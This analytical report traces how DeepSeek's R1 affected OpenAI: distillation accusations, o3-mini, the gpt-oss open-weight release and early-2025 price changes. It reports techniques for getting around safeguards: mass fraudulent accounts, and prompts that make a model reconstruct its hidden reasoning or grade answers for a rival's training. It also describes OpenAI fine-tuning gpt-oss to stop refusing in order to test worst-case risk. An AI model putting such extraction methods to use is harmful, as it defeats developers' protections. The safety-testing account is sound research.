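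But the accusation, even if true, doesn't contradict some of DeepSeek's figures. Nearly all of the $5.6 million for V3 was the cost of pretraining, and processing a token takes the same amount of computing whether a person or ChatGPT wrote it. Training on ChatGPT's outputs might produce a better model for the same money, but the developer still has to train it on its own chips. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, is therefore wrong to treat the allegation as contradicting DeepSeek's reported costs and hardware.

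R1's low API price is also mostly unrelated to the accusation. V3's design made R1 cheap to run, regardless of where its training data came from. Distillation could explain part of the price gap only because DeepSeek had lower research costs to recover than OpenAI.

### Why outsiders could not settle it

OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it and trained on it, but this doesn't rule out distillation. Nolan suggested that the step-by-step form of o1's visible answers might have been enough to help a rival. A developer could also use o1's final answers to grade its own model's answers. And DeepSeek needed only a few thousand readable examples to start R1's training, so requests for them could easily go unnoticed among those of ordinary customers.

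Users had noticed that DeepSeek's chatbot sometimes said it was ChatGPT or referred to OpenAI's policies. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told AP News that the most likely reason was that DeepSeek had trained on millions of conversations with ChatGPT (*Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, 2025). Allen thought this was also why the company did not disclose its training data.

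DeepSeek's chatbot could have learned to call itself ChatGPT from ordinary web pages, because people had posted so much of ChatGPT's writing online by 2024. The mistake is good evidence that the chatbot's training data contained text from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek bought that text through an API or collected it from the web. AP News also pointed out that chatbots often make things up.

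Lutz Finger, a technology investor who lectures at Cornell, thought DeepSeek had probably used distillation, but that this would be hard to prove because the practice is easy to disguise. OpenAI could see its customers' queries but not DeepSeek's training data.

The accusation is compatible with Mark Chen's statement that DeepSeek had independently found some of o1's core ideas. The two conflict only if the accusation is that R1's ability to reason came from o1. OpenAI did not publicly claim that, though Sacks came close to doing so.

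### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people found it hard to sympathise with OpenAI. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* responded to the news with several lines of written laughter, because OpenAI had built its own models on other people's work, largely without permission. The New York Times and some prominent authors were already suing it over this. Finger called the complaint "ironic — or even hypocritical" and said that training ChatGPT on articles from Forbes and The New York Times had also violated those publishers' terms of service.

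This reply somewhat weakens OpenAI's claim that it was wronged. 404 Media noted that AI companies facing such lawsuits do not deny collecting the material, but argue that they are allowed to. OpenAI was asking for more control over its models' answers than it had allowed many writers over their articles. DeepSeek was at least more consistent, since it had invited everyone to distil R1. None of this affects what R1's cost showed, or whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI suspected.

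### DeepSeek's account

In January 2025, media outlets reported that OpenAI's researchers suspected DeepSeek of using the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek answered the accusation in September, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek's team told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

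The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* also explains where the training data came from:

- **Pretraining.** The team used ordinary web pages and e-books for V3's base. It noticed that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and accepted that the base "may" have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately added any such text in the final phase of pretraining.
- **Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero.** The reasoning problems for the project included 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 from programming competitions.
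- **Readable examples for R1.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept the correct, legible ones. Human annotators and V3 then rewrote them in a more conversational style.
- **Writing and other general tasks.** R1 reused examples from V3's own fine-tuning.

The account is most convincing for R1-Zero, which was rewarded for its final answer and format and had no worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study published in April, noted that R1-Zero's problems came "from unknown sources". Even if OpenAI's models had supplied some of them, each problem would have included only a question and a final answer to check R1-Zero's answer against.

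The denial that Scientific American reported covers reasoning examples, but the shortcut Gupta described would mainly involve ordinary chat. DeepSeek could therefore have taken that shortcut with V3, and passed the results on to R1, without contradicting the denial.

DeepSeek also ran an experiment to show that its method did not depend on o1. It applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, a month before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 2025 exam, written after Qwen released the model, it scored 18.1% against 4.6%.

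A model can therefore learn to reason better by this method without training on any of o1's answers. But 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%, so the experiment can't show that R1 reached its score without OpenAI's outputs. The training data for Qwen's model could also have included text from GPT-4 and other models that predate o1.

OpenAI's work may still have helped R1 through V3's base model. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that R1's reinforcement learning needs a base model whose guesses are already fairly good. If all the model's attempts at a problem are wrong, they earn the same reward, and the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. V3's base model did guess well, and Science News raised the possibility that this was partly because its training data included other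 models' answers from the web. In that case, DeepSeek would have benefited from OpenAI's work, as would any developer that trained on recent web data.

Other researchers mostly accepted DeepSeek's denial. Huan Sun, of Ohio State University, called it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed DeepSeek's paper on R1, could not be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on examples from OpenAI, but he thought other labs' attempts to reproduce the method showed that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) said in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that they had released samples of their data with the models, but outsiders could not check the denial directly without the full training data.

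### From R1 to later models

OpenAI had taken its concerns to the government long before the Nature paper. On 13 March 2025 Christopher Lehane (2025), its vice president of global affairs, sent the White House proposals for a national AI plan. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* quotes him describing DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled". He also proposed that a top tier of countries ban Chinese models that "create security risks such as the risk of IP theft". Liang, DeepSeek's founder, controlled its parent fund. The Chinese government could still pressure the company, but that alone does not show that it was state-controlled.

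OpenAI raised distillation again in a memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. According to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said DeepSeek was using the outputs to train R1's successor. FDD added that DeepSeek employees had allegedly concealed their access by using third-party routers and unauthorised resellers.

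Anthropic published more detailed allegations eleven days later. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Their prompts asked Claude to do three things:

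- to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer;
- to grade answers, so that its marks could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning;
- to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that would pass Chinese censorship.

With the first technique, a developer can get around a hidden chain of thought by asking the model for a plausible reconstruction of it. Someone could in principle have tried this with OpenAI's models in 2024, but Anthropic was describing requests to Claude and did not mention R1.

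DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of the exchanges, or about 1%, while MiniMax accounted for over 13 million. The low share doesn't prove that DeepSeek gained little, because 150,000 exchanges is still many times the few thousand examples used to start R1's training. Anthropic also had export controls to defend. It argued that Chinese labs' progress depended "in significant part" on American models, so people were wrong to take that progress as a sign that the controls had failed.

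As the evidence about later models grew, some people became more certain about R1. In testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood wrote that DeepSeek had carried out a "distillation attack" in early 2025 to create R1. He cited a DeepSeek paper as describing the use of "external data", though such data need not come from OpenAI. The same month, the White House made a broader accusation in a memo that named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International, the White House warned that these campaigns could let foreign actors release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. ASIS added that "many experts" believed DeepSeek had made its chatbot this way.

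For R1, DeepSeek has admitted only that its base model's training data included OpenAI-generated text from the web. Reports of suspicious accounts in autumn 2024 rely on anonymous sources, and nobody has publicly connected data from those accounts to R1. The case against DeepSeek's later models is stronger because Anthropic has made a specific accusation under its own name. But Anthropic is a competitor, and even if DeepSeek later distilled Claude, it did not necessarily distil o1 in 2024.

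## OpenAI: o3-mini, staff complaints and the return to open weights

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on Friday 31 January 2025, two days after voicing its suspicions about distillation. The same day, Sam Altman told Reddit users he thought OpenAI had been wrong about open source, and Wired reported on how the company's staff had reacted to R1.

R1 probably did not change o3-mini's release date, but it helped persuade OpenAI to publish the weights of a language model for the first time since 2019. OpenAI did not do so until August, and Altman said competition from Chinese open models was not the only reason.

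### Was o3-mini early?

Wired reported that R1 had galvanised OpenAI's staff, who had worked to get o3-mini ready ahead of schedule. A company spokesperson told the magazine that the end of January had always been the goal.

Altman's earlier statements support the spokesperson. When OpenAI previewed o3 and o3-mini in December 2024, he said the smaller model would launch around the end of January, Quartz reported. On 17 January, three days before DeepSeek released R1, he posted that OpenAI had "finalized a version" and was "planning to ship in ~a couple of weeks" (reproduced in Windows Central). Reuters also reported the plan in *OpenAI finalizes 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). OpenAI (2025) announced the launch exactly two weeks after his post. The company maintained its account afterwards, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning in High Gear*.

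The rush Wired's sources described could still have been real. Altman's dates were approximate, and a team can fall behind a public deadline and then rush to meet it. Work also remained after 17 January, since he had promised to launch the model in ChatGPT and the API at the same time, and R1 may have made that work feel much more urgent. But OpenAI had chosen the model and the approximate launch date before R1 was released.

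In Futurism's *OpenAI Staff Turn Guns on Each Other After DeepSeek Humiliation*, Victor Tangermann called the launch of o3-mini "almost certainly intended as a response to DeepSeek". OpenAI may have let free users try o3-mini in response to DeepSeek, but it can't have developed the model for that reason.

For the same reason, o3-mini is poor evidence that Altman kept his 27 January promise to bring some releases forward. A few days after o3-mini, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent built on o3 that writes reports from online sources. OpenAI had given no public release date for deep research, so outsiders could not tell whether it was early.

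In December 2025 OpenAI was in a "code red", its name for an all-out effort against a competitor, and Fortune (2025) quoted Altman as saying that there had also been one over DeepSeek earlier that year. He thought it was "good to be paranoid and act quickly", though he played down how serious a code red was. His comments support Wired's description of a galvanised company, but they don't settle the argument about o3-mini because he did not say what staff had worked on during the DeepSeek code red.

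### What the staff complained about

R1 also prompted current and former OpenAI employees to tell Wired what they thought was wrong with the company. Most of their complaints were about how OpenAI had built o1, so the problems they described predated R1. OpenAI disputed parts of their account.

Several complaints were about the company's code base, the shared programs researchers use to train and test models. Researchers had developed o1 in an experimental code base built for trying ideas quickly, while the models behind ordinary chat had a separate, more dependable one. This was reasonable while o1 was an experiment, but once it became a product, some people wanted to move the work. Tangermann quotes an employee who recalled colleagues asking, "shouldn't we do this in the main product research codebase?" The suggestion met "major pushback".

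The experimental code also wasted chips, according to Wired's sources. A training job reserves a group of chips and should release them when it finishes, but in this code base finished jobs sometimes kept idle chips reserved while other researchers waited. Altman wrote that same week that compute mattered more than ever. If the sources were right, OpenAI could have gained some by fixing its own software. Nobody said how many chips were idle, so the loss could have been minor or serious.

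Staff also complained about which teams leadership prioritized. OpenAI had separate groups for reasoning models and chat, and some people in the chat group felt neglected. "Leadership doesn't care about chat," a former member of that group told Wired. Some staff wanted a single model that could detect when a question needed careful reasoning. Paying ChatGPT users instead had to choose from a menu of models, which required knowing how they differed.

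Altman soon agreed with that last complaint, writing on 12 February that he wanted to do a "much better job simplifying our product offerings" and wanted AI to "just work". Goldman (2025) reported this in *What OpenAI's growing focus on product design tells us about AI's future* and also quoted Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI research scientist who had left to found a security company. Herbert-Voss said researchers at OpenAI were "kind of the first-class citizens". He was describing an earlier period, but he gave his name, and his description fits what the former chat team member said.

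Altman described the same tension in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* in March 2025, saying he had wanted to run a research lab and had not thought he was signing up to run a big consumer internet company. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, did not think products were suffering. He told Goldman that OpenAI had already moved towards building software on top of its models, and praised Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites.

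It is less clear whether any of this helped DeepSeek catch up. A former researcher told Wired that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was similar to OpenAI's, "but they did it with better data and cleaner stack" (the stack being the software used for training). This was only an impression, because outsiders could read DeepSeek's paper but had not seen its full training data or code base. R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had shown to the public four months earlier, so Tangermann went too far in concluding that o1's experimental state had allowed DeepSeek "to come out ahead". The messy code may still have slowed OpenAI down.

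### The Reddit session

The 31 January session lasted an hour. Vice listed six participants from OpenAI: Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, engineering head Srinivas Narayanan, and research leads Michelle Pokrass and Hongyu Ren. It noted that they left many questions and accusations about DeepSeek unanswered, although that happens with most subjects in sessions like this.

One user asked how DeepSeek changed OpenAI's plans for future models. Altman called R1 "a very good model" and said OpenAI would produce better ones, but would have "less of a lead than we did in previous years". Four days earlier he had promised "much better models" without mentioning the lead. He now conceded, without pressure from a journalist or an investor, that the gap had narrowed at least for some time.

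He also said that OpenAI was discussing whether to release model weights. In the version posted by Willison, he wrote, "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", and said OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy". He added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that it was "not our current highest priority".

Others often dropped those two caveats when they repeated the remark. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), an AFP news agency story, included them in the text, but its headline presented his personal opinion as a statement that OpenAI "needs" a new strategy after the "DeepSeek shock". Altman did not mention DeepSeek in his answer. The connection is still a natural one to draw, because he was answering eleven days after R1's release, in a discussion where people kept bringing DeepSeek up.

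Weil sounded less ambitious. He said OpenAI might open older models that were no longer at the cutting edge, but he gave no timeline (Business Today, 2025). Releasing those models would have been a small concession for the company and would have done little to compete with R1.

### From "not our highest priority" to a promise

OpenAI's position changed over the next two months. In February, Altman ran a poll on X asking whether people wanted an open model at about o3-mini's level that would need a GPU, or one small enough to run on a phone. According to Digitimes, 53.9% preferred the o3-mini-level model.

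On 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model with reasoning abilities in the coming months. In a post quoted by TMTPost's *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI’s First Open-Weight AI Model in Years* (2025), he wrote that "other priorities took precedence" before, but "now it feels important to do". OpenAI still had several key decisions to make and would first ask developers what would be useful, as Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* also reported.

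He wrote that OpenAI had been thinking about such a release for a long time. This may well be true, since the company was already discussing the subject by 31 January. If so, DeepSeek did not give OpenAI the idea. But the idea seemed more important in March than it had in January, and R1's success is an obvious possible reason.

Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, asked industry insiders about other motives. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data and AI company Databricks, did not see the plan as mainly a reaction to DeepSeek. He pointed to customers that OpenAI could not serve with closed models, such as a bank that might refuse to send client data to outside servers or a manufacturer that might want AI inside factory machines with no internet connection. Both could use a downloaded model. Rao also believed that value was moving from models to the systems companies build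 around them, a view that suited Databricks, which sells such systems.

Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, similarly noted that Google had both Gemini, its main family of closed models, and Gemma, a smaller open family. A customer that wanted to run some work in the cloud and some on its own machines could use Google's models for both, but an OpenAI customer had to find another company's model to run on its own machines.

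Rao said that Llama had made Meta the West's leading developer of open models, and that OpenAI would also have to compete with Meta to win influence among developers. Altman plainly had Meta in mind when he wrote that OpenAI would not do anything "silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users from its open model, a restriction in Llama's licence.

Some of the commercial motives would have existed without R1, but DeepSeek made them stronger. A bank that wanted to run a capable reasoning model on its own servers in February 2025 could download R1, while OpenAI and Meta offered no such model for download. Losing those customers had done OpenAI little harm as long as the best open models were well behind its own.

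The plan was hard to reconcile with what OpenAI was telling Washington. Goldman recalled that one reason OpenAI had previously given for not releasing open models was that Chinese firms might use its technology to improve their own. Now Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn that the US needed to "strike a balance between open and closed models" for democratic AI to prevail over the Chinese Communist Party's. He said open models spread democratic principles and closed ones protected America's strategic advantage. Rao said OpenAI was "definitely talking out of both sides".

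Lehane's two arguments are compatible if the open model is good enough to attract developers but well behind OpenAI's best. Rao predicted such a model, big but not too big, because OpenAI could not afford to give away a competitor to its paid products.

In April, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman on stage how much DeepSeek's arrival had shaken him. In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Altman never said how much, but replied that open source had "an important place" and described OpenAI's plans. He promised something "near the frontier" and better than any open model then available, and admitted that OpenAI had been "late to act", according to Search Engine Journal.

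### Two delays

OpenAI planned to release the model by the end of June, but that month Altman postponed it until later in the summer. He said that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time (The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*), but did not say what it was.

He postponed it again on 11 July, a week before the new launch date, this time without setting another. He wrote that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". A company can correct or withdraw a closed model, but he said published weights "can't be pulled back", Gizmodo reported. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, called the model phenomenal but also said its release could not be undone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

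OpenAI's later publications suggest that its safety explanation was at least partly true, though companies sometimes cite safety when a product isn't ready. OpenAI's safety paper compares the model with Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, so OpenAI must still have been testing that month.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI released two models on 5 August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a permissive licence that allows commercial use. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, though it had published models for speech and images in between. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid reasoning models, and could run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. The smaller one performed about as well as o3-mini, the level people had voted for in February, and needed only 16 gigabytes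 of memory, so it could run on a good laptop.

Like R1, the gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts and show their full chain of thought, which OpenAI had hidden in o1. As with o1, OpenAI did not directly train the chain of thought, so that developers could monitor it for misbehaviour. It advised developers not to show this reasoning directly to users.

OpenAI declined to compare its gpt-oss models with DeepSeek's or other Chinese systems, saying it would let others test them and "make up their own minds" (Goldman, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, 2025). Each developer's published scores for its own model allow a rough comparison between gpt-oss and the original R1. The gpt-oss figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and are for the highest reasoning setting, without tools for the first two tests.

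| | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 71.5% | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 49.2% | 62.4% | 60.7% |

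On these tests, OpenAI's model clearly beat the original R1, which had embarrassed the company in January, while using about a seventh as many parameters per token. But by then DeepSeek had released an improved R1 and other Chinese companies had strong open models, so the table can't show whether Altman kept his promise to beat every open model available.

He kept the other half of the promise, to release a model near the frontier, but gpt-oss held that position only briefly. OpenAI launched GPT-5, its new flagship, two days later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025). Rao was about right in predicting a good model that would not threaten the paid products.

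According to OpenAI's model card, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3, the run would have cost $4.2 million, less than DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million. Altman introduced the models as the result of "billions of dollars of research". Both figures can be right, because the $4.2 million, like DeepSeek's figure, covers only one training run.

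### Testing a deliberately misused version

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, including to stop refusing dangerous requests. Testing only the released version therefore reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to find out before publishing gpt-oss. The company trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release them.

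The altered models performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model. They did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's risk rules, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed. OpenAI had three outside expert groups examine the method and adopted many of their recommendations. However, OpenAI was still judging its own product against its own threshold, and no such test can rule out a cleverer attack in later years, when the weights will still be in circulation.

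OpenAI also assessed how much the release would add to the harm that was already possible. It compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team, which it had declined to do for general ability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss, so OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. It probably underestimated the Chinese models because it had not put them through the same hostile training, so the added risk may have been even smaller.

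DeepSeek had therefore made OpenAI's release easier to justify and more attractive commercially. If R1 and its successors had stayed closed, gpt-oss would have been a much larger step beyond existing open models, and OpenAI could not have used this argument. The same reasoning could make each release a little easier to justify than the last, since every new open model joins the baseline for the next.

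### How much credit OpenAI gave DeepSeek

OpenAI did not publicly credit DeepSeek at the launch. It told reporters that the models were a proactive effort to give users what they wanted, though Goldman thought they were also "clearly a strategic response" to open-source competition. In its announcement, OpenAI did not name DeepSeek but said that open models made in the US would help spread "democratic AI rails". Altman spoke of an open AI stack "created in the United States, based on democratic values". Both were probably drawing a contrast with Chinese models.

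About two weeks later, Altman was more direct. He told reporters that without OpenAI's release, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models" (CNBC, republished by Newsio, 2025). He said this was a factor in the decision: "Wasn't the only one, but that loomed large."

This is the best evidence for DeepSeek's influence on OpenAI's strategy, because it is on the record and comes from the person who announced the decision. But Altman was warning in the same conversation that the US underestimated China, so he had a reason to present gpt-oss as a defence against Chinese AI. He was also talking about Chinese open models as a group, which by August 2025 included several that developers liked. NDTV listed both Kimi K2 and DeepSeek among the models that had influenced him. Kimi K2 cannot have affected the plan he announced in March, because it was not released until July,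 and DeepSeek was the Chinese developer getting the most attention when OpenAI changed its mind.

Customers also had the needs that Rao and Curran described. OpenAI's announcement named partners, including the telecoms company Orange, that were trying the models on their own premises to keep data secure. The rivalry with Meta was probably a weaker motive by the summer, because Llama 4 had disappointed developers in April. That left Chinese companies as the main competition for anyone offering a strong open model, which may be why they "loomed large" in Altman's account.

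### Guarding the rest

OpenAI became more secretive about its other work during the same months. In July 2025 the Financial Times, citing people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had overhauled its security to guard against corporate espionage. The work began in 2024 but accelerated after DeepSeek released its model in January, according to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) also attributed the link with DeepSeek to the newspaper's unnamed sources.

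OpenAI's security measures included closer vetting of staff and biometric checks on entry. The company kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, which makes it harder to steal a model's weights. Employees could see only the projects they had clearance for. For example, The Decoder reported that staff could discuss o1 with the people working on it only if they had been granted access. OpenAI built o1 before R1 came out, so DeepSeek can't have been the original reason for that rule.

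These measures, such as fingerprint scanners at the office, also do little to prevent what OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. If DeepSeek did prompt the tighter security, it was more likely by convincing OpenAI that Chinese rivals were close enough behind to make good use of stolen secrets.

The release of gpt-oss was fairly consistent with the clampdown. Goldman reported that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis had pointed out that OpenAI built the open models only from publicly known architectural components. For instance, they use a common technique to shrink the key-value cache. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, thought this was the best a company could do if it wanted both to help developers and to protect its business. DeepSeek had shared more in January, when it published a new training method along with R1.

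## Changes to prices and free access, January to March 2025

The launch of o3-mini was one of more than a dozen changes to prices and access that AI companies made between late January and mid-March 2025. OpenAI publicly credited R1 with one of its changes, showing more of o3-mini's chain of thought. R1 probably also encouraged OpenAI and Microsoft to give free users a reasoning model, though neither company said so. For most of the other changes, the only link to R1 is that they came after it. OpenAI had announced one of them months earlier, and some have better explanations than R1.

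Prices in the table are in dollars per million tokens read and per million written.

| Date (2025) | Company | Before | After | Public plan before R1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Microsoft | R1 not in Azure's catalogue | R1 available to Azure customers | No |
| 29 January | Microsoft | Copilot's Think Deeper, based on o1, for subscribers | Free, with limits | None known |
| 31 January | OpenAI | No reasoning model for free ChatGPT users | o3-mini free to try | For the model, but not for free access |
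| 31 January | OpenAI | 50 o1-mini messages a day for Plus and Team subscribers | 150 o3-mini messages a day | None known |
| 31 January | OpenAI | o1-mini at $3 / $12 | o3-mini at $1.10 / $4.40 | For the model; none known for the price |
| 5 February | OpenAI | ChatGPT search for anyone with an account | No account needed | Yes, in October 2024 |
| 5 February | Google | Flash Thinking on a site for developers | Also free in the Gemini app | None known |
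| 5 February | Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.075 / $0.30, doubled for long prompts | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at $0.075 / $0.30 for any length | None known |
| 6 February | OpenAI | Brief outline of o3-mini's reasoning | Detailed summary | None known |
| 10 February | DeepSeek | V3 at a promotional price | V3 at full price | Yes, in December 2024 |
| 12 February | OpenAI | GPT-4o for free users, with limits | Promise of unlimited GPT-5 | None known |
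| About 20 February | xAI | Grok 3 for subscribers | Free for a time | None known |
| 24 February | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 / $15 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $3 / $15 | Not applicable |
| 25 February | Microsoft | Limits on free use of Think Deeper and Voice | Unlimited | None known |
| 26 February | DeepSeek | R1 at $0.55 / $2.19 all day | 75% off for eight hours a day | None known |
| 13 March | Google | Deep Research for subscribers | Free a few times a month | None known |

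### Why OpenAI showed more of its reasoning

When o3-mini came out, users could see only an outline of its reasoning. This made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). OpenAI also charged them for the hidden reasoning as output. *Reasoning in High Gear* pointed out that R1, Google's Flash Thinking and QwQ, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, all showed users their reasoning.

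Visible reasoning helps users find where an answer went wrong. It also helps competitors, because a model distilled from the full reasoning learns to imitate every step, including how to notice a mistake and try another approach. A summary leaves out most of the steps, so a model trained on it learns much less. Imitation was a bigger risk for OpenAI, which sold access to its models, than for DeepSeek, which had invited others to distil R1.

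OpenAI's leaders discussed this problem in the Reddit session on 31 January. Altman told a user that OpenAI would soon show a more helpful and detailed version of the reasoning, and gave "credit to R1" for changing the company's view. Kevin Weil said that showing all the reasoning would lead to "competitive distillation", but that OpenAI knew some users wanted to see it and would look for a balance.

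OpenAI made the change six days later. After o3-mini finishes reasoning, it reviews the raw chain of thought, removes anything unsafe, simplifies complicated ideas and can translate the result into the user's language. TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* reports OpenAI's explanation that users had said following the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers. OpenAI said the raw version would stay hidden because it was "hard to understand". It did not mention DeepSeek or the risk of imitation, although Altman and Weil had just talked about both.

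Some users were disappointed that they still got a summary, and others accused OpenAI of copying DeepSeek. TechRadar's writer had criticised o3-mini a few days earlier for revealing so little compared with DeepSeek, but thought the new version was a big step forward. *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) described the change as coming "in the wake of" R1. Given Altman's remark, R1 influenced the change.

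Anthropic took a bigger risk on 24 February by letting users read the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The leading American companies therefore differed on how much to protect their models' reasoning.

### Free reasoning models

On 23 January, Altman wrote, "big news: the free tier of chatgpt is going to get o3-mini!", in a post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users* (2025). He promised Plus subscribers "tons of o3-mini usage". This was three days after R1's release and four days before Nvidia's shares collapsed, so he cannot have been responding to the collapse.

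Altman could have been responding to R1. On 17 January he had promised o3-mini in both ChatGPT and the API without mentioning free users. DeepSeek then released a free reasoning model, and within days Altman was offering one too. A company can change who has access to a model in a week, which is too little time to change the model's design.

OpenAI had a mixed record of reserving its latest models for paying users, though TweakTown's *OpenAI CEO confirms latest AI model is now free for the public* called the decision "a pleasant departure from OpenAI's usual strategy" of doing so. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that free users could use GPT-4o, with tighter limits, when it launched in May 2024. The company also tended to give free users features it had first sold to subscribers. Voice conversations reached them after about two months in 2023, and web search after less than seven weeks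 in 2024.

Subscribers had been able to use OpenAI's reasoning models since 12 September 2024, so by January 2025 a free one was arguably due. o3-mini was also small and cheap to run, which made free access more affordable. R1 may have affected only the timing of a release that OpenAI would have made within months anyway. Still, OpenAI noted at the launch that o3-mini was the first reasoning model it had given free ChatGPT users. They got it at its medium setting, while subscribers could also choose a slower version that reasoned for longer.

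Microsoft offered free access to an OpenAI reasoning model two days before ChatGPT did, and the model was stronger than the one ChatGPT later made free. On 29 January Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced that Think Deeper, a feature of the company's Copilot assistant, no longer required a subscription. "This now gives everyone access to OpenAI's world class o1 reasoning model in Copilot," he wrote, in a post quoted by Thurrott (2025). Microsoft had introduced Think Deeper in October as an experimental paid feature in some markets.

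Microsoft began offering R1 to Azure customers on the same day, which suggests that it was thinking about the two models together, though it may have planned the Copilot change earlier. On 25 February, it removed the remaining limits. Microsoft's *Announcing Free, Unlimited Access to Think Deeper and Voice* said that many users had been hitting the limits and warned that they might still face delays at busy times. It gave no sign that DeepSeek was a reason for the change.

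Google had less to change because Flash Thinking was already available in AI Studio, its site for developers. On 5 February, Google added the model to the Gemini app. *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app* (Google, 2025) stressed that the model was available "at no cost" and that users could see its thought process, which were both also selling points of R1. But Google had been showing Flash Thinking's reasoning before R1 came out, and adding a model to the app after testing it with developers was an ordinary next step. Google limited another new experimental model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, to developers and subscribers.

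Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 for subscribers on 17 February. A few days later it opened the model to everyone, joking that it would stay free until the company's servers melted. xAI had already made an earlier version of Grok free in December 2024, before R1's release. As a newcomer with few users, it also had reason to offer its best model for free regardless of DeepSeek.

### Search, Deep Research and the promise of GPT-5

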